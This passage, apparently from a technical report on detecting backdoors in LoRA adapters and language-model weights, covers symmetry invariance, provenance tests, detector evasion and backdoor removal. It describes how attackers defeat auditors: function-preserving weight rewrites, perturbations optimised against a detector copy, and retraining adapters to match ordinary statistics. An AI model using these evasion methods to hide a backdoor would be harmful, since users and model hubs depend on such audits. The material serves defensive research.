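The verdict is therefore the same for every factorisation of an adapter, so an attacker who searched them all would find only one score, even knowing every detail of C. But that verdict can be wrong, and an auditor that misses a backdoored adapter in one factorisation will miss it in all of them.

One of the guarantee's three conditions is that everything the auditor uses must be computed from y. Adding even one raw feature, such as the ratio of the norms of B and A, breaks the guarantee.

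The arithmetic must also be exact, but in practice computers round. *SELF* (2025), which presents a method for fingerprinting language models, reports that a reordering that would preserve the output in exact arithmetic changed a model's output scores by 0.0000821 and its fingerprint by 0.0049. If rounding changes the auditor's input by at most ε, and the score changes by at most L times as much, then the verdict can change only for files whose scores lie within Lε of the threshold. The developer can send those files to a slower test.

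Finally, a canonical form must have no unresolved ties. Cha and colleagues sort neurons by all their numbers, so any neurons that remain tied are identical and their order doesn't matter. But equal or nearly equal singular values can make an adapter's canonical form jump, as explained earlier, and then no finite L exists. Whoever writes the file also chooses its singular values, so a developer can't assume that near-ties are rare. An auditor that reads ΔW directly avoids this problem.

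### Exact changes outside the symmetry

The proof covers only the symmetry under which y is invariant. For example, Cha and colleagues' reader was invariant to neuron order but not to neuron scale, and it lost most of its accuracy when they rescaled the neurons.

Function-preserving changes to the weights have no downside for the attacker, because the model behaves as before. An attacker who can run the auditor, or a good copy of it, can keep trying equivalent files until one passes. In May 2026, Merrill and Medley reported in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* that such changes had defeated an auditing tool for language models.

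Evasion is difficult to defend against because nobody has a complete list of symmetries for a full model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they can't fully enumerate the output-preserving changes for any nontrivial deep network. Researchers in their field have studied this kind of evasion for longer.

### What provenance tests have learned

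A provenance test uses two models' weights to judge whether they share an ancestor. Developers want such tests because someone could copy a model, rewrite its weights and claim to have trained it from scratch. The copier can change the weights as freely as someone hiding a backdoor can.

In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed that further training barely changes the direction of a language model's weights, treated as one long vector. Models descended from LLaMA-7B had a high cosine similarity to it, while independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero. When they added a training penalty that pushed a model's weights away from their original direction, its performance quickly deteriorated.

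Reordering neurons changes the direction without any such cost. They therefore replaced the raw weights with three products of matrices, designed to survive reordering of the feed-forward neurons, reordering of the residual stream, and invertible changes inside attention heads. With E as the embedding matrix, one of them is

E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ.

An invertible change between queries and keys cancels in the middle, and a reordering of the residual stream cancels against E.

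Zhu and colleagues found that the products leave out the normalisation gains, which lie between the embedding and the attention matrices. Rotating the residual stream and choosing new gains therefore changes all three products but not the model's output. Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring matrices before computing the products would fix this. But Zhu and colleagues infer that the feed-forward product uses the gate and down matrices. If so, it would still depend on how the scale of each SwiGLU channel is divided between the up and down matrices.

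Their first test matches each feed-forward neuron in one model to a similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the matched neurons are in the same order. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. One of these models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in Llama 2's original training. But anyone can defeat this test by reordering the neurons.

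Their robust test matches the neurons twice, once by their gate outputs and once by their up outputs, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Suppose someone copies a model with three neurons and stores them in the order 3, 1, 2. Both matchings recover that order, so they agree. For unrelated models, the matchings would agree only by chance, and close agreement is practically impossible with thousands of neurons. The test relies on a conjecture that nobody can generally reorder the gate rows without reordering the up rows in the same way.

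The table compares four models with Llama-2-7B. "Rewritten" models have the same outputs as the originals but different weights. The last two columns work like p-values, so a tiny number means the models are related.

| Model | Related? | HuRef's three similarities | Neuron-order test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| AmberChat | No | 0.13, −0.01, 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
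| Rewritten Llama-2-7B | Yes | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.52 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Rewritten Vicuna | Yes | 0.16, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.69 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

By HuRef's measure, a rewritten copy of Llama-2-7B looked no more like Llama-2-7B than an independently trained model did. The robust test survived all six kinds of change on Zhu and colleagues' list: reordering the residual stream or the feed-forward neurons, rotating the residual stream, rotating queries and keys, replacing the gains, and rescaling the feed-forward matrices. (Their proof that outputs stay the same leaves out rotary position encoding, so in a Llama model the query–key rotations must also respect its coordinate pairs.)

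Because the researchers couldn't test every possible change, they also replaced Vicuna's 32 feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with new blocks trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The robust test still linked every new block to Llama 2, and the weakest of the 32 results was about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. This is encouraging, but the new blocks were trained only to imitate the originals, not to evade the test.

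The robust test runs both models on text and compares the activity of their neurons, so it isn't a pure weight-space method. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) use only the weights. They multiply each residual block's outgoing matrix by its incoming one, which cancels the effects of reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons. Even independently trained models share a component of this product that is proportional to the identity matrix, so Thakur and Khoury subtract that component and compare what remains.

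The score didn't change when models were rewritten in ways that preserved their function, while simpler weight comparisons became less reliable or failed. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to LLaMA-2. But its guarantee doesn't cover rotating the residual stream by Q, because that turns each product M into QMQᵀ and the score compares the products entry by entry.

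These results probably make auditing for backdoors look easier than it is. A provenance test looks for traces of an entire pretraining run, spread over billions of weights, and removing them could require repeating much of that training. A backdoor can come from a small number of poisoned examples, so it may leave much less evidence and be easier to disguise. The lesson about symmetry still applies to backdoors, though. HuRef's products handled every change they were designed for but failed on one outside that set.

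### Changes that almost preserve the function

No useful auditor can be invariant to every small change, as explained earlier. At best, its verdicts have a margin that protects them from changes up to a certain size. For example, if a file's score is 0.3 above the threshold and a certain amount of noise moves scores by at most 0.1, that noise can't change the verdict.

Larger changes to a model can weaken even evidence designed to survive modification. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares methods for tracing a model's origin and reports that similarity dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models, both for raw weights and for HuRef's invariant products.

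For backdoored adapters, the main evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who tried to get finished adapters past PEFTGuard by perturbing their weights. Random noise never succeeded, even when strong enough to damage the adapter. Changes optimised against a copy of the detector did get adapters through. The most aggressive changes usually weakened the backdoor, the adapter's ordinary performance or both, and they conclude that evasion involves a considerable trade-off.

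That conclusion seems too reassuring. After milder changes, a minority of adapters passed the audit, while backdoors on average still worked almost as well as before. The study reports the evasion rate and the backdoor's success rate separately, as averages over all the adapters, but a defender needs to know how many adapters both passed the audit and kept a working backdoor, because an adapter that passes after losing its backdoor isn't a failure of the auditor.

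### Retraining for ordinary statistics

An attacker could also train a new adapter with both the backdoor and ordinary-looking weights. Its ΔW wouldn't be equivalent to the old adapter's, so the auditor's invariance wouldn't affect whether the adapter passes the audit.

The newer adapter detectors haven't been tested this way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a trade-off between how well a backdoor works and how hard it is to detect, but call robustness to fully adaptive attacks an open problem. Pitzalis and colleagues didn't test an adversary who imitates ordinary spectral statistics either, and list this as future work.

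One reason to expect such a trade-off is that a backdoor has to override the model's normal behaviour whenever the trigger appears, which may require a strong, specific change to the weights. However, the 20-number detector constrains an adapter in only 20 ways, a tiny fraction of the number of dimensions in the update to even one matrix. This doesn't prove that training would find a working backdoor with ordinary values for all 20 numbers, but it gives little reason to expect a severe trade-off. Richer detectors may be harder to evade, although a detector that takes all of ΔW as input may still rely on a few patterns.

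A developer could measure the trade-off between evading detection and keeping a backdoor effective by training backdoored adapters under increasing pressure to resemble ordinary ones, then plotting the detection rate against the backdoor's success rate. One round wouldn't be conclusive, so the developer should retrain the detector on the new adapters and repeat the experiment, to see whether evasion starts to weaken the backdoor more or the detector keeps missing the adapters.

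### Converting files before auditing and serving them

A model hub could convert every adapter to canonical form, audit the converted file and give users that same file. It would store the balanced factors described earlier, with the scale included and negligible components dropped. The hub should run the audit after rounding the numbers to their final format, so that the audit covers exactly what users download.

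Equivalent files can behave differently after quantization, factor-by-factor merging or further training. Users should therefore get the converted file, in which the host's choice of factors replaces the uploader's.

Converting adapters creates problems for honest publishers. Someone who resumes training from the converted adapter may get different results, and a digital signature on the original file won't match the converted one. The host also needs a separate procedure for variants such as DoRA. Converting each matrix on its own doesn't remove linked updates inside an attention head, so the auditor still has to check each head's matrix products.

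For full models, the host can fold in the normalisation gains and standardise the scale of each SwiGLU channel, but undoing an unknown rotation of the residual stream is much harder. Zhu and colleagues tried to find the rotation that best aligned a weight matrix in one model with its counterpart in another. The method also aligned independently trained models, so they judged it unreliable. A likely reason is that a rotation has about half as many degrees of freedom as a square matrix of the same width has entries, which is enough to bring even unrelated matrices fairly close together.

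### Unusual factor balance as a warning

An unusual balance between B and A could mean that someone has rewritten the file, but it can also have innocent causes, such as the LoRA+ and rebalancing methods described earlier.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 adapters on a hub is malicious, and that half of the malicious ones and 5% of the others have an unusual balance. Among 100,000 adapters, the warning would flag 50 malicious and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged files would be malicious. A normal balance doesn't show that an adapter is safe, because an attacker can easily restore it. The host should use the warning only to decide which files get slower tests first, and should record it before conversion removes the evidence.

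### Checking outputs as well

A check that uses only a model's outputs can miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but it is immune even to symmetries that nobody has listed. It is therefore the best complement to a weight-space auditor whose list of symmetries may be incomplete.

If the host uses both a weight-space auditor and output checks, an attacker has to pass two different tests. To limit the number of output checks, the host could run them on every file with a suspicious or borderline score from the auditor, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, a file that evaded the auditor would never get an output check.

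### Training on the worst transformation

Instead of the random copies used in ordinary augmentation, worst-case training looks for the copy that the auditor handles worst and trains on that one. For a file w with label y, it minimises the average of

max over g of loss(C(gw), y).

If C is already invariant to the symmetry, every g gives the same loss, so searching for the worst one is pointless. Worst-case training is most useful for symmetries that the developer can sample but can't remove exactly, and for small changes such as noise. Small changes require the same label check as ordinary augmentation.

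This should help more than random augmentation, but without a guarantee. The search covers a limited range of transformations and may miss the worst one, and an attacker can search for longer or outside that range.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

If the host or user still can't tell whether a file has a backdoor after these checks, they can try to remove any that might be there. Sun and colleagues tried three removal methods on an adapter that classifies film reviews.

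| Method | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on clean data | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Fine-mixing combines the suspect weights with those of the original pretrained model and then trains on clean data. It brought the backdoor's success rate close to the 4.60% that Sun and colleagues report without an attack, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method needs clean data for the adapter's task, which a user is more likely to have than a hub is. The result also comes from a single task, with a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive removal.
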